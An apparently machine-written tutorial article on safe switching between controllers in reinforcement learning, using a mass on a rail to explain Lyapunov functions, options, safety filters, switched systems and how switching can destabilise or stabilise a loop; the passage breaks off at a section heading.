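# Safe switching between controllers: learning agents, switched systems and guarantees that hold for any choice

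## Plant, controller, stability and safety

Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical systems. A device such as a thermostat or cruise control repeatedly measures what the system is doing, works out a correction and applies it. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program instead learns to control the system by trial and error. Safe switching between controllers combines the two. Engineers design a small number of fixed control rules, and the learning program decides at each moment which one to use. Because the program may be partly trained, mistaken or choosing at random, the engineers want a guarantee about the rules themselves that holds whatever the program does.

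Stating such a guarantee takes some vocabulary, and a mass on a rail is enough to introduce most of it.

### A mass on a rail

The physical or simulated system that someone wants to control is the *plant*. In the rail example it is a mass of one kilogram on a straight, level, frictionless rail, with a motor that can push it either way. The *state* of the plant is the set of numbers that, together with the pushes still to come, fix its future motion: the position x, in metres from a mark on the rail, and the velocity v, in metres per second. The *control input* u is the push. Because the mass is one unit, the force equals the acceleration:

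dx/dt = v, dv/dt = u

The task is to bring the mass to rest at the mark, where x = 0 and v = 0. A *controller* is a fixed rule that turns the state into a control input, and both controllers in the example have the form u = −kx − cv. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the mass towards the mark, and the second acts like friction. The soft controller has k = 1, the stiff one has k = 4, and both have the same damping gain c. When the mass is at rest one metre from the mark, the soft controller pulls it back with a force of one newton and the stiff one with four.

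The plant and the controller acting on it form a *closed loop*, in which the state determines the input and the input changes the state. Once the control rule is in place, the equation dv/dt = −kx − cv has no free input, so the starting state determines all later states.

Substituting a solution proportional to e^(st) into the equation of motion gives s² + cs + k = 0, whose roots are s = (−c ± √(c² − 4k))/2. If c² is smaller than 4k, the roots are complex with real part −c/2, and the mass swings back and forth inside an envelope that shrinks like e^(−ct/2). If c² is 4k or more, the square root is real but smaller than c, so both roots are negative and the mass returns without repeated swings. The motion dies out in both cases, so for k = 1 or k = 4 and any c above zero, either controller, used without switching, returns the mass to its rest position from any start. With c = 0.4, both loops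 oscillate inside an envelope that takes about 23 seconds to shrink to a hundredth of its size.

### Stable, convergent, safe

The target is *stable* if a mass that starts close to it stays close. More exactly, for every distance ε there must be a distance δ such that any trajectory starting within δ of the target stays within ε of it forever. *Convergence* means that the distance to the target shrinks to zero over time. Engineers call the combination *asymptotic stability*, and they usually mean this when they call a controller stable. The soft and stiff controllers are both asymptotically stable.

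Safety, unlike stability, depends on which states the designer can tolerate. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, define a system as safe if no trajectory that starts in an agreed set of initial states ever enters the unsafe set. A stable system can therefore be unsafe. Suppose there is a wall across the rail at x = −0.5, c = 0.4, and the mass is released from rest at x = 1. Both loops are stable, but the mass hits the wall under either controller. Without the wall, the soft controller would carry the mass past the mark to −0.53 a little over three seconds after release, and the stiff controller would carry it to −0.73 in half that time.

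More damping reduces the overshoot. With c = 2 and the same start, the soft controller brings the mass to the mark without crossing it, and the stiff one overshoots only to −0.16. But a mass that passes x = 1 at five metres per second, heading for the mark, would still reach −1.15 under the soft controller if nothing blocked it. A claim of safety therefore means little unless it specifies which starting states it covers.

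A loop can also be safe without converging. With no damping (c = 0) and the soft controller in charge, a mass released from rest at x = 0.4 swings between 0.4 and −0.4 forever. It stays clear of the wall but doesn't settle on the mark.

Reaching a goal also needs a definition, because the damped mass, released from rest, approaches exact rest at the mark but never gets there in finite time. Designers therefore define the goal as a small region instead of a single state. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list five properties that a controlled system may have with respect to a set of states T. It may remain in T if it starts there; reach T; reach T and then remain there; return to T infinitely often; or converge to T. Avoiding the wall on the rail requires the first property, with T as the set of states where x is above −0.5. Reaching the goal region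 requires the second.

Strictly speaking, simulation cannot establish any of these properties, because a finite number of runs covers only a finite number of starting states. Perkins and Barto point out that for systems with infinitely many states all five properties are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every system. An engineer can still look for a certificate that works for the system at hand.

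### Lyapunov functions

The standard certificate goes back to the mathematician A. M. Lyapunov in the late nineteenth century. A ball rolling across a level floor loses its energy to friction, so it must stop, and one can be sure of that without knowing where or when. The mass on the rail allows the same argument. Its energy, counting the pull of the controller as a spring, is

E = ½kx² + ½v²

and along any trajectory of the closed loop

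dE/dt = kxv + v(−kx − cv) = −cv².

The spring terms cancel, leaving only the friction term, which is never positive. It is zero for an instant at each turning point, where v = 0. If the mass is away from the target at that instant, the pull −kx sets it moving again and the energy resumes falling, so the energy can stay constant only at the target.

A *Lyapunov function* generalises this energy. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory until the system reaches the target. Many texts use a slightly weaker condition. Kushwaha and Biron require only that the rate of change of V is never positive, which guarantees stability but not convergence. The undamped loop meets this condition, with dE/dt = 0 throughout, but does not converge. Proving convergence requires either an extra argument, like the one about turning points,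 or a function whose rate of change is strictly negative away from the target. For the soft controller with c = 0.4, V = ½x² + ½v² + 0.2xv is such a function. Its rate of change is −0.2x² − 0.2v² − 0.08xv, which is negative everywhere except at the target.

The designer can use V to prove safety through its *sublevel sets*, each of which contains the states where V is at most some number ℓ. Because V never increases along a trajectory, a trajectory that starts in a sublevel set never leaves it, so the set is an *invariant set*. If a sublevel set lies inside the allowed states, every trajectory that starts in it is safe for all time, and the designer can prove this without computing any trajectories.

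For the soft controller, the sublevel sets of the energy are the discs x² + v² ≤ r², which stay clear of the wall as long as r is below 0.5. The stiff controller has a different energy, whose sublevel sets are the ellipses 4x² + v² ≤ r². The ellipses that clear the wall allow the mass to pass the mark at almost one metre per second, compared with half that for the soft controller. These guarantees are conservative because they use only the fact that friction removes energy, not how much it removes. With c = 0.4, a mass that starts from rest at x = 0.9 under the soft controller gets no further than −0.47 and misses the wall, although its starting state lies well outside the discs that clear the wall.

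### Reinforcement learning

So far the rule has been fixed. In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* learns the rule. At each time step it observes the state, picks an available *action* and incurs a *cost*, and the system moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, and may involve chance. The aim is to minimise the expected total cost, often with later costs discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. (Much of the literature has the agent maximise a reward, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.) If each step has a cost of one unit until the mass reaches the goal region, the policy with the lowest total cost is the one that gets it there fastest.

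The agent learns which actions work well by trying them, including ones that look worse on the evidence so far. This is called *exploration*, and a common method is to take the best-looking action nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise. A bad random move loses a game in backgammon, but on a real plant it can break something. Suppose the mass is at rest on the mark and the agent, which sets the push directly, tries u = −2 for one second. The mass hits the wall after 0.7 seconds.

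Perkins and Barto note that, besides the risks of exploration, learning systems often perform poorly at first and may not improve steadily. Even after learning has stopped, it may be impossible to determine whether the final policy is safe in every situation. They concede that when engineers know the dynamics of the plant, the agent can learn in simulation, where a crash does no damage. I think this addresses the risks of exploration but not the difficulty of determining whether the final policy is safe.

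### Where the approach came from

Switching between ready-made controllers is older than its use with learning agents, and it began as a way to control a plant whose dynamics were not fully known. One early problem, due to Nussbaum, was to stabilise the one-dimensional system dx/dt = ax + qu when both a and q are unknown, including the sign of q, so the direction in which the control input u moves the system is also unknown. Nussbaum solved it with smoothly varying controllers. In the 1980s, *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems via Switching Control* built on the work that followed and used switching instead.

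This grew into a field in the 1990s. *Supervisory control of families of linear set-point controllers Part I. Exact matching* (Morse, 1996) describes a "supervisor", a simple high-level controller that connects one candidate controller after another to an imperfectly known process until the output tracks the desired value. *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) surveys the stability theory that such schemes need, including the case where the switching sequence is arbitrary. *Overcoming the limitations of adaptive control by means of logic-based switching* (Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse) compares the method with conventional adaptive control, which tunes one controller continuously. The purpose of switching throughout this work was to search for a correct controller. *Switching Adaptive Control* (Fu, 2014) describes this as a real-time search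 among an array of simple candidates, using a monitoring function and a switching law.

A group at the University of Massachusetts used switching for a different purpose. They understood their plant and wanted to control it efficiently. They built on an observation that dates back at least to Kalman and Bertram in 1960: there is usually more than one way to descend on a given Lyapunov function, and a designer can use that freedom to pursue a second objective. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000) let a learning agent use that freedom. (Engelbrecht had started this research as a postdoctoral researcher in the laboratory.) Their test problem was a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent must swing it to build up energy. The Lyapunov function was therefore the negative of the mechanical energy, which shows that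 V need not be an energy in the physical sense.

They proposed three designs:

- The agent may take only actions that lower the Lyapunov function by some minimum amount at every step.
- The agent may take any action that does not raise the function, and at each step there is a fixed chance that a trusted controller takes over and lowers it.
- The agent may do anything the motor allows, with the same random handover to the trusted controller.

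All three designs bring the pendulum to the target region with probability one. Perkins and colleagues call this "stable", a looser sense than the one given above. The first two designs also keep the state inside any sublevel set it has entered. The third does not guarantee this, so it puts no such bound on where the state goes before reaching the target. In simulation, the third design performed by far the worst early in learning and the best at the end, when it reached the target in about 6% less time than the trusted controller.

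The 2002 paper by Perkins and Barto gave the approach the form that later work cites. The agent switches among controllers that the designers have built using a Lyapunov function, so that any switching policy is safe and meets basic performance guarantees. The proofs assume nothing about how the agent chooses. However, someone must know the plant well enough to find the Lyapunov function, and restricting the agent to these controllers may exclude behaviour that is acceptable and more efficient. Perkins and Barto acknowledged both drawbacks and expected the guarantees to be worth them.

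## Choosing a controller instead of a control input

A learning agent can control the mass on the rail in two ways. A *direct* agent sets the push u itself at every time step. A *switching* agent only picks the "soft" or "stiff" controller, which then computes the push. To compare the two agents, we assume that both controllers have damping c = 2, the mass is released from rest at x = 1, and the motor can push with at most four newtons, the largest push either controller computes from that start.

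### Two agents on the rail

The direct agent has far more to choose from. If it decides ten times a second among 21 evenly spaced pushes between −4 and 4, there are about 17 trillion possible sequences of pushes in the first second. A switching agent that keeps each choice for half a second has four possible sequences of controllers in the same time.

Reducing the set of choices can make an intractable problem solvable. In *Hierarchical Optimal Control of MDPs*, McGovern, Precup and colleagues (1998) planned missions for a reconnaissance plane that had to observe sites in changing weather and return home before its fuel ran out. When the actions were tiny movements in any direction, the problem had billions of combinations of state and action, too many for standard planning methods. Replacing those actions with controllers that each fly the plane to one site reduced the number to 874,800,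 which made an exact solution feasible.

The direct agent must also make a new decision whenever the push needs to change. The switching agent can instead leave a controller in charge for half a second, and that controller keeps adjusting the push. If something knocks the mass, the controller responds without waiting for the agent's next decision.

The difference is largest before the agent has learned anything. A direct agent that picks +4 or −4 at random ten times a second leaves the mass a root-mean-square distance of about 23 metres from its start after ten seconds. If it happens to pick +4 every time, the mass ends up 200 metres away. A switching agent's worst sequence uses the stiff controller while the mass approaches the mark, which builds up the most speed, and the soft one after the mass has passed it, which pulls back the least. Even then, the mass gets no further than −0.22, short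 of the wall at −0.5, and each later swing is smaller. This depends on the damping. With c = 0.4, the same sequence makes the swings grow, even though each controller is stable by itself.

A good direct agent reaches the goal faster than a good switching agent. The goal region is the set of states within five centimetres of the mark at a speed below five centimetres per second. The soft controller alone takes 4.7 seconds to reach it, and the stiff one takes 3.3. Using the stiff controller for half a second and then the soft one takes 2.3 seconds, and no other schedule of half-second choices is noticeably faster. A direct agent can push at full force for about half the distance and brake at full force for the rest, which takes just under one second. Neither controller can do this, because its pull weakens as the mass approaches the mark and its damping term resists the motion all the way.

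### The controllers become part of the environment

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the standard model of such choices. The model adds *options* to a *Markov decision process*, the usual model of a reinforcement learning task, in which the probabilities of the next state and the cost depend only on the current state and action. An option consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy that picks the actions while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping at each step.

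On the rail, the "stiff" option can start in any state, follows the policy u = −4x − 2v, and stops after half a second. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step, so the model covers direct agents, switching agents and mixtures of the two.

Sutton and colleagues prove that a Markov decision process with any fixed set of options is a *semi-Markov decision process*, a decision problem in which actions may take different lengths of time. A semi-Markov decision process requires only that the state in which an action starts determines its expected cost and the probabilities of where and when it will end. Options meet this requirement because each has a fixed policy and termination condition.

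For the agent, the controllers are part of the environment, so it does not need the formula for the stiff controller. It learns that choosing "stiff" at rest at x = 1 leads, half a second later, to x = 0.66 and v = −1.07, and it learns the resulting penalty. Standard learning methods apply, but what the agent learns holds only for this library of controllers. If an engineer retunes the stiff controller, the same choice leads to a different state and the agent's estimates are out of date.

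The usual learning rule needs one change. Let Q(s, o) be the agent's estimate of the total discounted cost of choosing option o in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. When the option ends after k steps in a new state s′, the agent updates the estimate:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [r + γ^k min Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here r is the discounted cost that built up while the option ran, the minimum is over the options o′ available in s′, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. (Sutton and colleagues write the rule for rewards, with a maximum in place of the minimum.)

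Suppose each tenth of a second costs one unit, γ = 0.9, and the agent has just held "stiff" for five steps from rest at x = 1. The cost along the way is

r = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 = 4.095

In the new state, the agent's current cost estimates are 6 for soft and 8 for stiff, so it uses the lower one, 6. The discount over five steps is 0.9⁵ = 0.590, which gives a new total cost estimate of 4.095 + 0.590 × 6 = 7.64. If the old estimate was 5 and α = 0.5, the agent moves it halfway to the new one, to 6.32. The exponent k accounts for the length of the hold. With γ in place of γ⁵, the agent would discount the future as if only a tenth of a second had passed, and would get 9.5 instead of 7.64.

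### How long to hold a choice

The designer has to set the *hold interval*, which is how long the agent must keep each choice before making another. Shorter holds give finer control. On the rail, half-second holds allow the 2.3-second trip. With one-second holds, the agent cannot do better than leaving the stiff controller on throughout, because the mass is already moving too fast by the time the agent can switch.

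In a similar example from Sutton and colleagues, a mass subject to friction must move from rest at 0 to rest at 2. One controller drives it to 1, and another drives it to 2 but may take over only beyond 0.5. If the agent must let each controller finish, the mass nearly stops at 1 and the trip takes over 200 steps. Allowing interruptions reduces this to 121 steps, because the agent switches earlier.

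Suppose an agent follows a policy over options and knows the exact values of its choices under that policy. If it interrupts an option whenever switching has a higher value, a general theorem guarantees that its expected result is never worse than the original policy's, and is better if an interruption can occur. A half-trained agent does not have exact values, so the theorem gives little assurance about interruptions early in learning.

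Using each controller for longer at a time helps the agent explore. If the agent picks the soft or stiff controller at random every hundredth of a second, the choices average out and the mass moves almost as it would under a single controller with k = 2.5. The agent then sees very little of what either controller does over a longer period. In a simulated grid of four rooms, Sutton and colleagues gave some learners options that took them to a doorway. Even in the first episode, these learners reached the goal much faster than learners that could only move one cell at a time.

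Long holds also limit how often the agent can switch, and for some libraries a long enough minimum hold, or dwell time, is a condition for stability. Perkins and Barto used one-second holds for their pendulum, and a hold ended early if the pendulum reached the goal. Their safety argument did not depend on that length, because every certified controller added energy.

### Designs in between

Many systems give the agent more freedom than a choice between two controllers but less than full control of the motor. They differ in what can still go wrong when the agent chooses badly.

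An agent can tune a controller while it runs. On the rail, the agent would pick any k between 1 and 4, which makes the library continuous. The controller is often a PID controller, whose output depends on the error, its sum over time and its rate of change. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), many learning methods for industrial processes augment such a controller instead of replacing it.

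The limits on the tuning matter because small adjustments can add up. In *Differentiable Reinforcement Learning for Path Tracking by an Agile Fish-Like Robot* (2026), the agent outputs six numbers, and a fixed function maps them into set ranges, such as 0 to 1 for each steering gain. By contrast, the agent in *Cross-Platform Learnable Fuzzy Gain-Scheduled Proportional-Integral-Derivative Controller Tuning via Physics-Constrained Meta-Learning* (2025) adjusts each gain by a fraction of its current value. Eight ten per cent increases in a row would more than double a gain, and the update formula by itself sets no upper limit.

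Even a fixed range for k does not guarantee stability. An agent that can set k anywhere from 1 to 4 can produce every sequence that the soft-or-stiff agent can, including those that cause instability.

Another approach adds a learned correction to the output of a fixed controller. In the rail example, u = −x − 2v + δ, and the agent chooses only δ. *Res-HIL* (2026) credits Johannink and colleagues with demonstrating this approach on a real assembly task. The designer can set the correction to zero at first, as *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) does, so that training starts from competent behaviour. The designer can also keep the correction within fixed bounds, as *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) does with a frozen main controller.

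A small correction can still do damage. If the agent holds δ at −0.5, an eighth of the motor's limit, the resting position of the mass moves from the mark to x = −0.5, where the wall is. If the damping is only 0.4 and the agent always pushes in the direction of motion with half a newton, the mass keeps swinging 1.6 metres to either side. The cap limits how far the correction can move the mass, but the designer has to calculate that distance and compare it with the distance to the wall. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) scales its correction by a bounded confidence term and a gate, and states that it offers no formal guarantee of safety or stability.

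In *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) used an agent to set the gains of a robot arm's controller from a short record of recent motion. In their earlier work, the agent instead added a bounded torque to the controller, and a safety check overrode it when necessary. On complex arms, the check was active about 70% of the time. The new design had smaller tracking errors than a deeper network when the arm's friction had a short or medium memory of past motion. With a long memory, training was unreliable, and four of ten runs either diverged or collapsed to a policy that did not depend on the payload.

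A *safety filter* gives the agent still more freedom. The agent can propose any push, and the filter replaces it if it is unsafe. With the wall at x = −0.5 and a motor limit of four newtons, a mass moving towards the wall can stop in time as long as v² is below 8(x + 0.5), which allows nearly two metres per second at the mark. If a push would break this condition, the filter replaces it with a full-force push away from the wall. It lets every other push through.

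*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment, much as the options model treats controllers. A perfect filter, as the paper defines it, changes an action only when that action would take the system out of the largest set of states from which failure can still be avoided. With such a filter, every trajectory during training is safe, whatever the agent proposes, and the best policy under the filter performs as well as any safe policy can. In the paper's simulations, the filtered agents never violated the constraints and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones.

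A library may still be useful even though a filter keeps the system safe and leaves the agent its freedom. Finding the largest safe set is hard for a complicated plant, and an overcautious filter can reduce performance. Oh and colleagues also cite reports of "chattering", in which an agent trained without the filter keeps proposing unsafe actions and the filter keeps correcting them. In *FAITH* (2026) the filter is learned, but the paper's equivalence result assumes a perfect filter, so it applies to the trained one only as far as the training has succeeded.

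A filter also enforces only the constraints the designer specified. The filter in the rail example keeps the mass off the wall, but a bad agent can still send the mass to the right forever. A library of controllers in which every choice brings the mass closer to the goal would prevent that too.

### A humanoid robot with two controllers

*BAT* (Baek, Kim and Ha, 2026) uses a switching agent on a complicated plant, a humanoid robot. The library has two fixed controllers, both trained by reinforcement learning. The *decoupled* controller handles the arms and legs separately and is more precise with the arms, while the *coupled* controller moves the whole body together and is better at running. The controllers run 50 times a second and the agent chooses between them five times a second, so each choice lasts at least ten control steps.

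The agent combines two predictors. The first uses only the planned motion, which it represents as a sequence of short movement patterns from a vocabulary. The second also uses the robot's state. When they disagree, the agent follows the second if the sequence of patterns is familiar from training and the first if it is not. Motion demonstrations do not show when to switch, so Baek and colleagues tried up to 21 switching times for each pair of motions in one simulator and rechecked the promising ones in another.

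The incoming controller's target joint positions may be quite different from the current ones, so at each switch the system moves the joints smoothly from their current positions to the new targets. During training, the agent receives a penalty for each switch beyond the number of boundaries between motions.

The test was to complete a whole sequence of motions without falling. BAT completed 85.2% of 650 simulated sequences from training, compared with 52.2% for the decoupled controller alone and 29.2% for the coupled one. On 160 sequences of new motions, it completed 71.3%, compared with 30.0% and 23.8%. The gain was much smaller on single motions, where there is less need to switch. BAT succeeded on 95.6% of these, compared with 93.6% for the best other controller in the comparison.

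Baek and colleagues do not prove stability, and their results suggest that no proof is available for this library as it stands. A version of the agent trained without the guidance on when to switch had the same two controllers but completed no sequences. It switched more than six times per sequence on average, while BAT switched about once or twice. Either controller left on throughout would have done better, so the harm came from how the agent switched. The library is therefore not safe for every choice of controller. Baek and colleagues demonstrated selected motions on the physical robot, repeating each three times, but give no success rate. They report that poor tracking on the hardware can destabilise the switching, because the agent then receives unfamiliar readings from the robot.

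### What a library leaves out

The main objection to switching agents, which Perkins and Barto conceded, is that the library may exclude the best behaviour. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, an agent crosses a plane using controllers that each head for one of seven landmarks. Running from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps, while the best possible route takes 425. Interrupting the controllers early cuts the corners and shortens the trip to 474 steps, so better switching recovers most of the loss.

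For the pendulum, Perkins and Barto found a physical reason for the loss. Their certified controllers always push in the direction of the swing. Near the top of each swing, the pendulum moves slowly and gains little energy this way. It is better to push against the motion for a moment, so that the pendulum turns round quickly and returns to the part of the swing where pushing adds more energy. Pushing against the motion briefly lowers the energy, which the certificate rules out, so the restriction reduces performance somewhat once learning is complete.

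The designer can enlarge the library if its options are not enough for the task. In the four-room grid, the agent could not stop at a goal in the middle of a room using the doorway options alone, and adding single-cell moves solved the problem. However, McGovern and colleagues note that extra options can speed up or slow down learning, depending on how well they suit the task.

The larger drawback of adding a controller is that it can make safety harder to prove. If the designer adds constant pushes of +4 and −4 to the rail library, the agent can make the trip in one second, but it can also choose −4 repeatedly and drive the mass into the wall. A gentler controller may be stable by itself, but the agent can combine it with soft and stiff in any order, and some sequences may be unstable. If a Lyapunov function that falls in the two existing modes rises in the new one, the designer has to find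 another function, restrict when the agent may use the new controller, or leave it out.

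## The closed loop as a hybrid system, and how switching can destabilise it

Switching between soft and stiff controllers in the wrong sequence makes the swings of a lightly damped mass grow. To see why, we need a model that covers both the switches and the motion between them.

### Switched systems and hybrid automata

A *switched system* consists of a family of equations, one for each mode, and a switching signal σ that gives the active mode at each time. With z for the whole state,

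dz/dt = f_σ(t)(z) in continuous time, or z(k+1) = f_σ(k)(z(k)) in discrete time.

For the mass on the rail, z is the pair (x, v), and the family consists of the equations of motion with k = 1 and with k = 4. In *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007) allow only finitely many switches in any bounded time and require the state to be continuous. The mass therefore keeps its position and velocity at a switch, and only its acceleration jumps.

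A *hybrid system* is more general, because its state can jump as well as change smoothly. Engineers often draw one as a *hybrid automaton*, a diagram with a circle for each mode and an arrow for each possible switch. Every arrow has a *guard*, the condition under which the switch can happen, and a *reset*, which gives the state just after the switch. Shorten and colleagues use the example of a car with a manual gearbox. Each gear is a mode with its own equation for the speed, and the driver's gear changes are the arrows.

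The diagram for the rail has two circles, "soft" and "stiff", with an arrow in each direction between them. To model half-second holds, we add a clock to the state that runs in both modes. The guard on each arrow requires that the clock has reached half a second and the agent has picked the other controller. The reset sets the clock to zero and leaves x and v unchanged. If the mass can bounce off the wall, each circle also needs an arrow back to itself. Its guard requires that the mass is at x = −0.5 and moving left, and its reset reverses the velocity.

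*Hysteresis-Based RL* (De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) uses an equivalent description without a diagram. The state evolves continuously while it is in a "flow set" and jumps when it is in a "jump set". The jump set replaces the guards, and a "jump map" replaces the resets.

### What triggers a switch

A clock can trigger the switches, as in "soft for one second, stiff for one second, repeat", so the designer knows the switching signal in advance. If the modes are linear and the schedule repeats, stability is easy to check. Jungers (2015), in *(Discrete-time) Switched systems*, multiplies the modes' matrices over one cycle, and the system is stable if every eigenvalue of the product has magnitude below one.

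The state can also trigger the switches. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, give the example of an air conditioner that starts when the room gets too warm. The designer knows the rule, but the switching signal depends on the system's initial state.

An agent that is still learning switches controllers without a known schedule or rule. Jungers treats such a switching signal as a disturbance, so a stability result has to hold for every possible signal. This setting is called arbitrary switching. A trained policy with exploration turned off is a rule based on the state, and an engineer could analyse it like any other, but each further round of learning changes the rule and the analysis would have to be repeated.

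### Two stable controllers and a growing swing

Let c = 0.2. The agent uses the soft controller while the mass moves away from the mark and the stiff one while it returns. In the diagram, the guard from soft to stiff is v = 0 and the guard from stiff to soft is x = 0.

Suppose the mass leaves the mark at speed v₀. Under the soft controller its position is

x(t) = (v₀/ω) e^(−0.1t) sin ωt, with ω = √(1 − 0.01) = 0.995.

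The velocity reaches zero when tan ωt = ω/0.1, which happens after 1.478 seconds. The mass is then at a distance

X = v₀ e^(−0.1478) = 0.863 v₀.

The stiff controller now takes over with the mass at rest at X. The motion is

x(t) = X e^(−0.1t) (cos ωt + (0.1/ω) sin ωt), with ω = √(4 − 0.01) = 1.997.

The mass is back at the mark after another 0.811 seconds, and its speed there is

2X e^(−0.0811) = 1.844 X = 1.844 × 0.863 v₀ = 1.59 v₀.

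So each half-swing, from the mark out and back, takes 2.29 seconds and multiplies the speed by 1.59. The motion on the other side of the mark is a mirror image, so the speed keeps growing. After ten half-swings, or 23 seconds, the mass is moving about 100 times as fast as at the start. If it leaves the mark at ten centimetres per second, heading away from the wall at x = −0.5, it hits the wall about 12 seconds later. By contrast, the mass would lose 27% of its speed in each half-swing under the soft controller alone, and about 15% under the stiff one alone.

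An agent could arrive at this rule without aiming to destabilise the system. The stiff controller gets the mass back to the mark sooner, and the soft one uses less force while the mass is moving away, so a shortsighted agent penalised for both time and force might combine them.

An agent can produce the same growth without observing the state, by repeatedly running the soft controller for 1.478 seconds and then the stiff one for 0.811 seconds. The matrix for one such cycle has eigenvalues −1.59 and −0.40, so the swings grow from every starting state except those on a single line through the target. With more damping, the growth factor under this rule falls to 1.28 at c = 0.4 and drops below one when c exceeds about 0.63.

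The decay rates of the separate modes are not enough to predict whether switching will destabilise the system. With c = 0.2, both envelopes on the rail shrink as e^(−0.1t). Jungers gives a discrete-time example in which the two matrices have identical eigenvalues, of size just below one. The system is stable if mode 1 runs where the two coordinates have opposite signs and mode 2 runs where they have the same sign, but it becomes unstable if the two modes are swapped.

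### Where the energy comes from

The energy is ½x² + ½v² for the soft controller and 2x² + ½v² for the stiff one. The table lists both energies through one half-swing that starts at one metre per second.

| Moment | x | v | Soft energy | Stiff energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the mark (soft on) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Turning point (switch to stiff) | 0.86 | 0 | 0.37 | 1.49 |
| Back at the mark (switch to soft) | 0 | −1.59 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

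The soft energy falls from 0.50 to 0.37 while the soft controller is on, and the stiff energy falls from 1.49 to 1.27 while the stiff controller is on. Each Lyapunov argument is therefore correct for its own mode. But while one energy falls, the other rises. Under the soft controller, the stiff energy changes at the rate

4xv + v(−x − cv) = 3xv − cv²,

and 3xv is positive while the mass moves outward. Under the stiff controller, the soft energy changes at the rate −3xv − cv², and −3xv is positive on the way back. The agent always switches to the controller whose energy has just gone up.

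The motor supplies the extra energy. The mass moves out against a weak pull, and at the turning point the switch quadruples the pull that brings it back. Friction removes 0.35 units of energy over the half-swing, while the change of controller adds 1.12. Lin and Antsaklis explain divergence in switched systems in general the same way, as the system failing to absorb the energy that frequent switching adds.

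If the rule is reversed, so that the stiff controller is on while the mass moves outward and the soft one is on while it returns, neither energy ever rises. The speed falls to 0.39 of its previous value in each half-swing of 2.44 seconds, a much faster decay than with either controller alone. Depending on the switching policy, the same library can therefore perform better than its best member or fail completely. One way to rule out failure is to find a common Lyapunov function, a single function that decreases in every mode.

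### Two unstable controllers and a shrinking swing

Switching can also stabilise a system whose modes are all unstable. If c = −0.2 on the rail, the damping term pushes the mass along instead of slowing it down, and each controller alone makes the swings grow. This system is the earlier one with time running backwards, so if the stiff controller is on during the outward motion and the soft one during the return, the speed shrinks by a factor of 1.59 every 2.29 seconds.

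Jungers gives a discrete-time example with two modes, each of which would diverge on its own. Mode 1 multiplies the first coordinate by −1.1 and the second coordinate's own contribution by 0.4. Mode 2 multiplies the first coordinate by 0.2 and the second by 1.3. Alternating the two modes is stable, because the product of their matrices has eigenvalues −0.22 and 0.52.

These examples work only when the switches are well timed. Arbitrary switching includes staying in one mode forever, as Lin and Antsaklis point out, so a library with an unstable mode cannot be stable under arbitrary switching.

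### Boundaries in the state space

A trained policy that picks controllers divides the state space into regions and uses one controller in each. If the agent chooses by comparing cost estimates, the boundary between the soft and stiff controllers' regions is the set of states where the two estimates are equal. The system's behaviour at this boundary depends on the direction in which each controller moves the state.

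In the growing swing, both controllers carry the state across the boundary in the same direction, so the agent switches once at each crossing and the mass moves on. The swing grows because of the order of the modes, not because of a fault in any individual switch.

If the controllers on both sides push the state towards the boundary, the state cannot leave the boundary. Jungers uses the example dx/dt = −sign(x), in which a point moves left at unit speed when x is positive and right when x is negative. From x = 1, the point reaches zero after one second, where the equation does not define a velocity. Mathematicians usually extend the definition so that the point stays on the boundary. In higher dimensions, it may move along the boundary, which is called *sliding motion*.

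A computer can only approximate sliding. If it updates the direction ten times a second and the point starts at 0.95, the point arrives at −0.05 and then jumps between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. This rapid switching is called *chattering*. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a quadcopter that flies along the centre of a narrow gate and may keep alternating between maximum and minimum thrust because of a rule that is optimal in continuous time. To remedy this, the paper adds a third choice, halfway between the two extremes.

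*Zeno behaviour* is the extreme case, in which infinitely many switches occur in a finite time. Suppose the library for the rail contains constant pushes, and the agent pushes the mass towards the mark with four newtons while it moves away and two newtons while it returns. A mass that leaves the mark at speed v₀ stops after v₀/4 seconds at a distance of v₀²/8, and returns to the mark at speed v₀/√2. Each half-swing, out and back, therefore takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first speed is one metre per second, the half-swings last 0.60, 0.43, 0.30 seconds and so on, and infinitely many of them take 2.06 seconds in total.

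No motor can follow infinitely many switches in a finite time, and a simulator that computes every switch exactly would never get past 2.06 seconds. Shorten and colleagues exclude such signals by definition, since they allow only finitely many switches in any bounded time interval. An engineer who uses their results must therefore make sure that the actual switching rule cannot produce such a signal.

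Training partly determines how much time a learned policy spends near a boundary. *Differentiable Hybrid-Action Neural Feedback Control for District Heating Networks* (2026) compares two ways to train a network that turns heating equipment on and off. With the deterministic method, nearly half of the on/off decisions for the electric boiler lay within one unit of the threshold, and the boiler's power control switched far too often. The other method adds randomness to the decisions during training, which penalises borderline choices because they flip at random. With this method, the median margins from the threshold were 12 or more. For the heat store, the two methods switched about equally well.

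### Why noise makes a policy switch back and forth

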